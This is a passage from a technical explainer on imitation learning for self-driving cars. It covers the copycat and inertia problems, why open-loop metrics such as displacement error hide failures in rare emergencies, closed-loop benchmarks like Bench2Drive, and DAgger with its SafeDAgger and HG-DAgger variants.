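In the earlier ten-second recording, the driver starts braking at 3.6 seconds and stops at 5.1 seconds. At 20 frames per second, that is 2 changepoints in 200 frames, so ε_CP is 0.01. Suppose another policy brakes at the right moments, but its pedal values are typically off by 14% of the full change. Its loss is 0.14², or about 0.02, twice the copycat's. Cloning would choose the copycat, which never brakes. If the typical error fell to 7%, the loss would be about 0.005 and cloning would choose the policy that brakes.

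Wen and colleagues say that this argument is not fully rigorous. It compares only two policies, and a third might both drive better and fit the recordings better than the copycat. For example, a policy could repeat the previous action most of the time but respond to the road at changepoints. A large network can learn such a mixture, so what matters in practice is which changepoints it learns to respond to.

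### Why the start of an emergency is easy to ignore

The start of an evasive maneuver is a very rare changepoint. At the 100-Car rate, about one frame in 100,000 is evasive. If a maneuver lasts two seconds and the log has ten frames per second, the maneuver fills 20 frames, and in the last 19 the driver was already braking or steering one frame earlier. Only the first frame requires the policy to respond to the hazard, and such frames make up about one in 2 million. At 20 frames per second, they make up about one in 4 million.

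Suppose two policies respond equally well to traffic lights and ordinary stops, but in emergencies one responds to the hazard while the other keeps copying. On the scale above, copying adds only 1/2,000,000 to the second policy's average loss. If responding to hazards makes the first policy brake for even a few harmless pedestrians, its loss may well be higher. Because emergencies are rare, a policy gets little practice with them, and relying on the wrong cue barely raises its average loss.

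Human reaction time adds to the problem because repeating the previous action still counts as correct in every frame between the warning and the driver's response.

Missing the start of braking also does much more harm on the road than the loss reflects. In the recording, the policy gets one frame wrong, and in the next frame the human is braking, so copying works again. On the road, no human brakes for the policy, so the next frame shows a car still at full speed, and a copycat keeps going. Chuang and colleagues describe this happening when a pedestrian steps into the road and the copycat usually brakes late or not at all.

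Policies that predict a path several seconds long have a milder version of the problem. If the target covers the next 6.4 seconds, it includes the braking in every frame from the 6.4 seconds before braking starts, so extending the current motion is wrong for many frames instead of one. But the hazard isn't visible yet in most of those frames, so training on them penalizes extending the current motion while giving the policy little chance to learn the right cue.

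### The inertia problem

The best-documented failure of this type in driving is a car that stops and doesn't start again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*. Their policy received a single image and the car's speed. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light, for instance, nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, as do other stationary cars, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle. It then stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

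A failed trip counted as an inertia failure if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such trips grew with the amount of training data, which fits the copycat explanation.

To make the policy depend less on the speed input, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network to estimate the car's speed. The image features then had to include visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, curves and traffic lights. In dense traffic, this raised the share of successful trips from 28% to 42% in familiar conditions and from 13% to 24% in a new town with new weather. They still saw cars get stuck, and they say the method is not a final solution.

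The same association can make a moving car keep moving, which is more dangerous. In one of the 2021 test drives by Wen and colleagues, a policy with image history accelerated straight into a slow car ahead. Chuang and colleagues show both failures in similar policies. One car stopped for a pedestrian and never restarted, and another crossed an intersection and failed to stop behind a vehicle.

Newer planners have the same weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to network designs that give the planning module direct access to the car's speed and motion, so the module can plan without using the scene. It proposes separate branches for planning from the scene and planning from the car's own motion, combined afterwards. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026), a paper on driving models that use language, cites earlier results in which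 planners scored competitively using only the car's own motion and its route, and calls shortcut learning an open problem in driving.

### Hiding the history

The simplest remedy is to give the policy only the current image, but whether this works depends on what else the policy receives. In 2021, Wen and colleagues tested policies in dense traffic on NoCrash, with and without the car's speed as an input. With speed, a policy that used one image completed 43% of trips, and a policy that used seven completed 33%. Without speed, the single-image policy completed only 9%, and the seven-image policy completed 26%.

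So history is harmful when it mostly reveals the previous action, but useful when the policy has no other way to measure motion. In an emergency, the policy also needs to know how other road users are moving. A single image shows where a van is, but gives little sign of whether it has started to pull out.

A compromise is to hide the history at random during training, as Waymo's ChauffeurNet does with the car's past motion. Wen and colleagues tried hiding parts of the past images, with a dropout rate of 50%, but this barely changed the success rate in either setting.

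### Giving more weight to action changes

If a policy learns to copy the previous action because changepoints are too rare, a developer can give changepoints more weight in training. Wen and colleagues (2021) first train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Frames that it predicts badly are probably changepoints. In their driving tests, they give the 10% of frames with the largest errors five times the normal weight when training the driving policy.

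In the ten-second example, the average weight becomes 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the copycat's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × 5 / 1.4, or about 0.036. If the better driver's errors are spread evenly over all frames, its loss stays at 0.02, so minimizing the loss now selects the better driver.

The measured losses follow this pattern. The table shows the losses with speed as an input, measured on held-out frames and multiplied by 100.

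| Policy | Loss at changepoints | Loss on other frames | Loss on all frames | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 4.22 | 1.16 | 1.46 | 43% |
| Image history | 4.81 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 33% |
| Image history, changepoints weighted | 3.73 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 43% |

Adding history made predictions worse at changepoints and better everywhere else, as expected if the model was copying. Weighting reversed both effects and reduced collisions from 52 to 43 per 100 trips. When speed was not an input, which makes history more useful, weighting raised successful trips from 26% to 37% and cut collisions from 61 to 45 per 100 trips.

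Performance depends on which frames get more weight. When Wen and colleagues instead used a standard boosting method, which gives more weight to frames the policy gets wrong, only 3% of trips succeeded with speed as an input. When they weighted frames by how rare each type of action was, 20% succeeded. With very large weights on changepoints, the policy sometimes could no longer follow its lane. The method could also amplify errors in the recordings, since a random twitch of the pedal is as hard to predict as a real response.

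The method probably helps only indirectly in emergencies. It gives extra weight to a tenth of all frames, nearly all of which show ordinary driving, such as turning or stopping at a light. At the 100-Car rate, the start of an evasive maneuver would go from one part in 2 million of the total weight to about one in 560,000. The method may help more by teaching the policy to respond to the road at ordinary changepoints, which would make it more likely to do so in an emergency. The tests don't measure this separately, though dense traffic on NoCrash includes pedestrians who step out without warning.

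### Removing the previous action from the network

Wen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the information that lets a model copy the previous action. An encoder network condenses the observation history into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next action from that list. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the same list, while the encoder is trained to prevent this.

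Consecutive actions are usually similar, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one. The adversary therefore receives the correct next action as well. Training then pushes the encoder to remove only the information specific to the previous action, and the encoder can keep what the two actions have in common.

On simulated robots that observed only their joint positions, the method raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296 for the walking robot (the expert scored 2,428) and from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper (the expert scored 1,780). It mostly stopped working with camera images. It raised the share of successful trips by two or three percentage points in the 2021 driving tests, and did slightly worse than no remedy in Chuang and colleagues' tests.

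Chuang and colleagues get a similar effect without an adversary. One part of their network looks at the image history and learns to predict only how the action will change from the previous one. Repeating the previous action doesn't help with this task. A second part combines the resulting features with the current image to choose the action. Training the second part doesn't update the first, which keeps the first from learning to supply the shortcut again.

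The next table compares the remedies on NoCrash in dense traffic in the training town, using models that do not receive speed as an input. DAgger has an advantage because it uses more than 100,000 additional actions from the expert.

| Method | Successful trips, Wen and colleagues (%) | Successful trips, Chuang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 9 | 13 |
| Image history, no remedy | 26 | 34 |
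| History hidden at random | 25 | 36 |
| Adversarial removal | 27 | 31 |
| Changepoints weighted | 37 | 42 |
| Action change predicted separately | not tested | 52 |
| DAgger | 28 | 43 |

Predicting the change separately worked best. It also reduced the share of cars that stopped in the test with copied images from 40.88% to 16.18%, while weighting changepoints reduced it to 22.96%. Even the best policy failed on almost half of its trips.

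### Testing causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the wrong cue in advance. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection at each step. Each subset corresponds to a hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions. They then test the hypotheses in one of two ways:

- **By driving.** The policy acts with a given subset of inputs, and its total reward shows how good the hypothesis is.
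- **By asking.** The expert says what to do in the states where the subsets disagree most.

A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for 30 inputs. To avoid trying them all, the method estimates how much each input adds to the score on its own.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the driving version found the true causes within tens of attempts and nearly matched policies that had never received the previous action. On Pong and one other Atari game, it matched them. Asking the expert also worked on MountainCar and Hopper but failed on the Atari games. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to do as well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

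The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, such as a position or a speed. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues used a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In 2021, Wen and colleagues could not get this approach to scale to driving images. Testing by driving a real car also puts a possibly confused policy in control. To find out which inputs the policy uses in emergencies, a developer would have to stage emergencies, which in practice requires a simulator.

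### Is it really about causes?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that these failures are ordinary covariate shift and that the causal explanation is mistaken. Its example is a car approaching a yellow light. The policy has learned that the previous action predicts the next one, so when it brakes by mistake, that braking becomes part of its next input and it keeps braking.

The argument depends on the meaning of *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things appear related. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the confounder is the previous state and action, but in their experiments the policy could observe all the relevant variables. If the data also covered every combination of state and previous action, plain cloning would eventually learn the right response, because the recordings would include cases where the brake light was on and the driver didn't brake. On this view, cloning's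 failures come from too little data and from networks that can't represent the expert's behavior. The paper reports that cloning gave reasonable results in repeats of earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better optimization and different networks.

This is a good objection to the experiments but less reassuring about emergencies. A log of competent driving contains almost no frames in which a pedestrian is a few meters ahead and the driver isn't braking yet. Those are the frames needed to separate the two cues, and more ordinary driving would add hardly any.

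The driver may also respond to something the policy can't observe. According to the paper, a hidden cause of this kind would do harm even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the brake-light example this way, with the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the light and the braking. Suppose a driver brakes because of a horn and the car has no microphone. The only sign of danger in the policy's inputs is that the car is already slowing down, so continued braking is the best prediction from those inputs, and more recordings of the same kind would only reinforce it.

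The difference between the two explanations therefore matters most when choosing a remedy. If the hazard is visible, training examples in which the previous action doesn't predict the hazard should help. If it isn't visible, the policy needs another sensor or must slow down whenever a hazard might be hidden.

Robotics researchers still run into the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues mention the dispute over names and call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They trained a small network to correct a large robot model's actions, using moments when a human operator took over. In a simulated task where the robot had to place a flexible pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with the correction network. Success fell to 40.0% when the correction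 network also received the large model's proposed action as an input.

More data would not fix this version. The training target is the operator's action minus the proposed action, so to match it exactly, the network would have to cancel the proposal and learn the whole task from scratch, which a small network can't do from a few corrections. Leaving out the input solved the problem, but a driving policy can't always do without its own speed and recent motion. Guo and colleagues observe that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless developers ask an expert while the policy is running, which is a general but expensive solution.

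## Why average prediction error does not reveal the gap

A policy can predict recorded driving better than another and still drive worse, as the Grand Theft Auto policy with motion history did. Developers who compare policies by prediction error may therefore pick the one that drives worse, and they are especially likely to miss failures in emergencies.

The usual measure for policies that output a path is the *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the predicted positions and the recorded ones. For a path of K waypoints,

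ADE = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖

where p̂ₖ is the predicted position at waypoint k and pₖ is where the recorded car actually was. Researchers then average this over all test frames. Many papers call it the L2 error.

### A safe path with twice the error

Suppose a car is moving at 12 meters per second toward a stopped vehicle 25 meters ahead, with room on both sides. The recorded driver swerves left. The path has six waypoints, half a second apart, and all three policies below match the driver's forward speed.

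| Policy | Sideways position at each waypoint (m) | ADE (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves left, like the driver | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3 | 0 | Misses the vehicle |
| Drives straight on | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75 | Hits the vehicle |
| Swerves right | 0, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −3, −3 | 3.5 | Misses the vehicle |

Whatever the shape of the swerve, its mirror image has exactly twice the error of driving straight into the obstacle.

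Timing errors cause the same problem. In the parked-car recording, the driver slows from 12 to 3 meters per second. A policy that brakes one second early ends up 9 meters behind the recorded position, and one that brakes a second late ends up 9 meters ahead. Their final errors are equal, but only the policy that brakes late hits the parked car.

Averaging over a whole test set hides rare errors, even very large ones. A path that ignored the parked car was off by 23 meters on average. Suppose a policy makes an error that large in every frame whose 6.4-second target includes any part of a near-crash maneuver. At the 100-Car rate, about one frame in 24,000 meets that condition, so the average error over all driving rises by about a millimeter.

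### Planning without cameras

nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, was for years the standard open-loop test. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network, AD-MLP, that receives no camera images or laser scans. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Over three seconds, its average error was 0.29 meters. VAD, a well-known camera-based planner, had an error of 0.37 meters.

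Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set the command to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than 2 meters sideways in the next three seconds. When a driver swerves that far around an obstacle, the command therefore reveals part of the path the model must predict. Without the command, the error was 0.35 meters, still slightly below VAD's.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. They also measured how often predicted paths crossed the edge of the road.

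| Planner | ADE (m) | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 | 8.62% |
| Small network, car's own motion and command only | 0.35 | 2.93% |
| VAD, without the car's motion | 1.25 | 3.82% |
| VAD, with the car's motion | 0.37 | 2.47% |
| The same, with blank images | 0.46 | 3.71% |

When Li and colleagues gave the driving planner VAD blank images, it could not detect anything, yet its error rose by only 9 centimeters. When they instead halved the speed reading it received, its error rose to 3.19 meters. They also added a map-recognition task to a simple planner of their own, which raised its displacement error from 0.55 to 0.96 meters but lowered the rate at which its paths crossed the road edge from 4.26% to 2.60%.

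These results are better evidence about the test than about whether a car needs cameras. In 73.9% of the nuScenes data, the car drives straight, so its current motion usually predicts the next three seconds well. The scenes last about 20 seconds each and total under six hours. At the 100-Car rate of one near-crash every 56 hours, we would expect about a tenth of a near-crash in the whole dataset.

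Counting collisions along the predicted paths doesn't help much either. AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.19% and VAD's was 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819, according to Zhai and colleagues. The standard check also used a grid so coarse that it found collisions in about 2% of the recorded paths, even though none had happened.

### Simulating the next four seconds

NAVSIM, the benchmark that rates paths from 0 to 100, addresses some of these problems. It excludes scenes in which holding the current velocity works well. It also simulates the predicted path for four seconds and scores collisions, road departures, progress and comfort, so a swerve to the right can score as well as a swerve to the left. Holding the current velocity scores 20.7, and a network given only the car's own motion scores 66.4.

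A planner can score well on NAVSIM without information about current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took a camera-based planner that scored 93.7 and replaced its current images with stored image features from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner then had information about the road layout but none about the vehicles and pedestrians around it. It still scored 91.1, higher than several recent camera-based planners.

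The altered planner avoided collisions partly by driving more slowly, especially where traffic is usually dense. In many scenes with a red light or a crosswalk, the car was also already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking. The score changed little on NAVSIM's second version, where other traffic reacts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a planner would start to brake for a new hazard. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with staged hazards, the same change hurt performance far more.

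In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for seven planners. The rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With only seven planners, such a correlation could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score. Waymo's ChauffeurNet, covered later, is another case in which the better driver had the worse open-loop score.

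NAVSIM's overall score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The correlation for its collision component was only 0.45, perhaps because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Displacement error may be more useful for comparing versions of one model. The same paper cites a Waymo result that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures both fall as a single type of network gets more data and computing power.

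### Rare scenes with human ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, an open-loop test that Waymo built specifically for unusual situations. Its 4,021 segments total about 12 hours and include construction zones, animals and debris on the road, vehicles that cut in, and pedestrians who behave unexpectedly. Some segments come from manual driving and others from Waymo's own software.

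Waymo says such situations occur with a frequency below 0.03%, based on a search through 6.4 million miles of logs. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. If each situation lasts 20 seconds at 12 meters per second, there is one about every 460 miles, which is several times the rate of near-crashes in the naturalistic studies. Most of the scenes are therefore probably difficult situations rather than emergencies.

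The dataset's *rater feedback score* allows for more than one good response:

1. A human rater finds the critical moment in the video.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them down to a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three paths and scores each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three must be acceptable.
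4. Software compares the policy's path with the three rated paths after three and five seconds.

If the policy's position is close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score s. Otherwise the score falls to

s · 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, using whichever of the forward and sideways ratios is larger. At 11 meters per second or more, the allowed distances after three seconds are 4 meters forward or back and 1 meter sideways. The policy gets the best of its three scores, averaged over the two times, but never less than 4.

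In the stopped-vehicle example, a rater might give the left swerve 10 and the right swerve 9. A policy that swerves right then scores 9, even though it has the largest displacement error. The policy that drives into the vehicle is 3 meters from both rated paths after three seconds, so its score at that point is at most 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, before the minimum applies.

The minimum score of 4 reduces the penalty for the worst failures. A policy that scores 8.5 in nine scenes out of ten and fails completely in the tenth still averages 8.05, which is higher than the 7.986 that won the 2025 challenge. The winner, Poutine, is a model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a path. Two other reasoning models scored 7.736 and 7.556, and a diffusion model without written reasoning scored 7.779. Poutine's training also used the rater score as a reward, which may explain more of its lead than the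 reasoning does.

Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between displacement error and rater score across 19 submissions. The WayNet model had one of the lowest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most.

The test still doesn't measure whether a policy can start an evasive maneuver, which is the hardest part of many emergencies. Raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react, so its recent motion may show that it is braking or turning. A copycat policy could continue that response even if it couldn't have started it. The policy also never drives, so the test can't measure whether it would recover from its own mistakes or how other drivers would respond.

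### Models that reason about rare scenes

A model that has read about road closures and accidents might handle them without many driving examples. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using the test portion of a dataset of 1,000 unusual real scenes, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. They scored each path against reference paths for several possible maneuvers. In a check on simulated drives, this score correlated at 0.59 with closed-loop performance, compared with −0.45 for displacement error.

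| Model | Writes out reasoning | Maneuver score | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.90 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.04 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.12 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.70 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.51 |

The best reasoning models clearly did better, but AutoVLA did worse than both models without reasoning. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Most average scores fall in the range that Wagner and colleagues associate with ignoring the route instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

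The models' paths often didn't match their written reasoning. Alpamayo 2 carried out all the actions in its reasoning in only 14% of scenes. For example, a model may write that it should slow down for a closed lane and then output a path at constant speed. When Wagner and colleagues used a simple motion model to execute the written actions, the paths were usually better than the models' own. Removing the reasoning improved some models' paths and made others worse, which suggests that the written reasoning has only a weak effect on the driving.

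### Emergency braking in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive comes closer to testing evasive maneuvers because the policy has to drive. It has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, five for each of 44 scenario types. Each route is about 150 meters long and has one main hazard or difficult maneuver. The emergency-braking category covers 12 of the scenario types, including a parked car that pulls out, a vehicle ahead that brakes hard and a pedestrian who steps into the road. According to *iPad* (2025), a paper on another driving model, the score for a category is its average success rate, and a route succeeds if the car completes it in time without a traffic violation.

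*UniDrive-WM* (2026) reports that AD-MLP, which beat VAD on nuScenes without using cameras, fails on every emergency-braking route. The table also includes figures from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). All these policies learned at least partly by imitating programs in the simulator rather than human drivers.

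| Policy | Expert it copied | Emergency-braking success |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | Think2Drive | 0% |
| VAD | Think2Drive | 18.6% |
| UniAD | Think2Drive | 21.7% |
| DriveTransformer | Think2Drive | 48.4% |
| ORION (uses a language model) | Think2Drive | 78.3% |
| SimLingo (uses a language model) | Rule-based program | 88.3% |
| TFv6 | Rule-based program | 91.7% |

So a cloned policy can learn to brake in emergencies without written reasoning. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the policies to the experts they imitated. Think2Drive learned by trial and error, and its speed varied by about 3 meters per second across three runs of the same hard-braking scenario, while the rule-based program drove identically each time. TFv6's version of that program also used only information that TFv6's cameras could capture, so the policy's input included the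 reasons for the program's actions. The policies also differ in design and training data, so it is hard to say how much the expert matters.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reduced the dependence on inconsistent experts by no longer copying their speed. The policy still learns its path by imitation, but a separate network rates seven possible speeds for the risk of collisions and of running red lights or stop signs. Emergency-braking success rose from 21.7% to 68.3% for UniAD and from 18.6% to 55.0% for VAD, but fell from 91.7% to 75.0% for TFv6. The gains did not come from the new speed objective alone. In a smaller test on UniAD, it lowered the driving score until the team also redesigned the planning part of the network.

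Better perception alone would probably not close the gap. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five imitation-trained planners that receive the exact position of every road user from the simulator. They succeeded on only 8% to 28% of the emergency-braking routes. Switching the best planner, PLUTO, to camera-based perception lowered its overall driving score only from 64.74 to 61.37. PLUTO averaged 79.8 on routes where a parked car pulls out but 10.0 on routes where a pedestrian crosses as the car turns, though each figure comes from only five routes.

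Even with rebalanced training data, FlowDrive scored less than half as much on interPlan, the benchmark with added hazards, as on ordinary nuPlan scenes. The score doesn't show how often it failed to evade a hazard.

### The true frequency of emergencies

Bench2Drive's training clips cover the same 44 scenario types as its tests, so emergencies are common in the training data. TFv6's high score therefore shows what cloning can achieve with plenty of consistent examples. It is weak evidence of how a policy would perform if trained on a human driving log in which one frame in 100,000 is evasive. The camera images are also synthetic, and the other road users follow the simulator's scripts and rules.

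Some of the benchmark's secondary measures can also be misleading. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly reflects how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The comfort limits come from ordinary human driving, so braking hard enough to save a pedestrian can lower a policy's comfort score.

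Needless braking is harder to detect. All 220 routes together cover about 33 kilometers, or 20 miles. A policy that brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles would probably never do so during the test. On real roads, where the 100-Car drivers had a near-crash every 2,600 miles, it would make two or three needless emergency stops for every necessary one. Any of those needless stops could cause a rear-end collision.

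## Expert corrections in the states the learner reaches

Competent drivers seldom make the mistakes a learned policy makes, so their data contains few recoveries. The most direct remedy is to let the policy drive and ask an expert what to do in the states it reaches. The standard way to do this is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011.

### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

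1. The expert drives, and training produces a first policy from the recording, exactly as in behavior cloning.
2. The current policy drives. It may drift, take a bend too wide or stop for no reason.
3. For every state on that drive, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The car doesn't carry out this action, which only goes into the record.
4. The new pairs join the data from all earlier rounds.
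5. Training produces a new policy from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

In the earlier lane example, the cloned policy drifted past 30 centimeters, where the log had no frames. DAgger would record the expert's steering at 30, 40 and 60 centimeters, so the next policy would train on examples of how to return. Because step 4 keeps the old data, the new policy still has to fit ordinary driving.

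In an optional version, the car takes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, and β shrinks each round. The first policies can be so bad that they reach states no later policy will visit, and using the expert's actions some of the time avoids collecting too many of those states.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is the uTε bound mentioned earlier, where u is the most that one wrong decision can cost if the expert then takes over, and ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself:

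J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. In the first drive, the expert makes all T decisions. In the second, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest. In the third, the policy makes the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Each change hands one decision to the policy, in a state that the policy's own driving led to. The cost changes only if the policy and the expert disagree there, which happens with probability ε on average, and it rises by at most u. The T changes together add at most uTε.

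For lane drift, u is small because an expert who takes over can correct the car within a few steps. A policy that makes ten decisions per second for a minute has T = 600. If u is 2 and the error rate is 0.001, errors add at most 1.2 bad steps, compared with at most 360 under the T²ε bound for cloning.

Just before a collision, u is much larger. In the parked-car recording, any delay means the car must brake harder. Suppose the tires can slow the car by at most 8 meters per second squared. The table shows what happens if the policy keeps the car's speed constant for a few decisions before the expert takes over.

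| Wrong decisions in a row | Braking the expert then needs (m/s²) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | Avoids the car |
| 1 | 6.7 | Avoids the car |
| 2 | 7.6 | Avoids the car |
| 3 | 8.8 | Collision, unless there is room to swerve |

The first two wrong decisions have almost no effect, but the third ruins the rest of the drive. If the third comes a few seconds into the one-minute drive, u is about 550 and uTε is 330, only slightly better than the bound for cloning. Because u is a maximum, a single state like this weakens the guarantee for the whole drive.

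DAgger also trains the policy to disagree with the expert less often, regardless of how serious each disagreement is. A disagreement on the third decision in the table counts no more than a slightly different steering angle on an empty street. AggreVaTe, a later method from Ross and Bagnell, trains on how bad the outcome of each action is when the expert drives afterwards. This requires knowing how bad that outcome is, which for a collision means simulating it.

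*BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving, records something close to this cost. Its software replays a route up to a chosen moment, imposes a fixed control policy for 50 simulator steps, and then lets an expert program recover. Because the intervention lasts 50 steps instead of one, the cost could be much higher than u.

The full guarantee for DAgger has further conditions. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, so the network must be able to fit both the expert's corrections and ordinary driving. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited driving in each round, though far fewer can be enough in practice. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, but a deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

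### Racing karts and jumping over obstacles

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human expert showed how to steer, and the kart moved at a fixed speed. The policy was a linear function of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image and steered five times per second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 points.

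With behavior cloning, adding more expert laps did not reduce the kart's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. At one lap per round and five decisions per second, 15 rounds take about 50 minutes of driving. With an older method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes the policies from all rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

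This result is good evidence that cloning failed because its training data lacked recoveries, since the same simple policy succeeded once it was trained on them. We can infer little from it about evasive maneuvers, because the kart couldn't brake and the test used the training track.

The second game used to test DAgger, Super Mario Bros., has enemies and gaps to avoid. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. When DAgger's policies reached such positions, the method recorded how the expert would get out and trained on those actions. The resulting policies covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300, so they still failed fairly often.

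### A person as the expert

On a real road, DAgger puts an unfinished policy in control of a car. The expert also has to steer without affecting the car, which people do badly. If the policy drifts left, for example, the expert may turn the disconnected wheel to the right. The car doesn't respond, so the expert turns the wheel further, and the recorded correction would have sent the car across the road.

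In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that the version with β isn't much better, because control passes back and forth at random. The expert's steering works only some of the time, so the car seems to respond late. They compare this to pilots who overcorrect and make an aircraft oscillate. In their simulations, DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, when the human had less control, and they suspect poorer labels were the reason.

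Road driving is also mostly uneventful, whether the expert or the policy is in control. At the 100-Car rate of one near-crash every 56 hours, an expert would have to label seven eight-hour days of driving to correct the policy in a single near-crash. A bad policy would cause additional emergencies, but from corrections in these it would mostly learn to recover from its own mistakes, and other cars would not pull out in front of it any more often.

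### Deciding when the expert drives

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which reduces the danger and the amount of labeling. A second network predicts whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert takes over, and only those states go into the training data.

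SafeDAgger was tested in the racing simulator TORCS, with a rule-based program as the expert and 40 other cars on each training track. SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger added the same number of examples in each round, but DAgger's were a random sample of everything the policy encountered. After three rounds, SafeDAgger's policy drove all three test tracks without leaving the road or hitting anything, and it improved much faster than DAgger's. Even the original cloned policy drove perfectly if the second network could hand control to the expert, which then drove 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it.

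SafeDAgger's test for a dangerous state does not measure braking, so a policy would pass if it drove straight at a stopped car while the expert braked in a straight line. The second network also uses image features from the policy's network, so if those features leave out a hazard, the second network will probably fail to detect it too.

In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the human sees danger and decides to take over. The human then steers the car back to a safe state, with full control and able to feel the car respond. The method adds only the human's actions from these recoveries to the training data.

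Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started from the same cloned policy. Over roughly a kilometer of test driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to prove much.

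The HG-DAgger paper also notes that the method is unsuitable where a human can't recognize and respond to danger quickly. Emergencies often leave too little time for this. Drivers in the 100-Car near-crashes already took more than a second to brake, and a supervisor must also judge whether the policy is about to respond. By then, the car may have passed the last point in the table at which an expert can avoid the collision.

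### Choosing which corrections to keep

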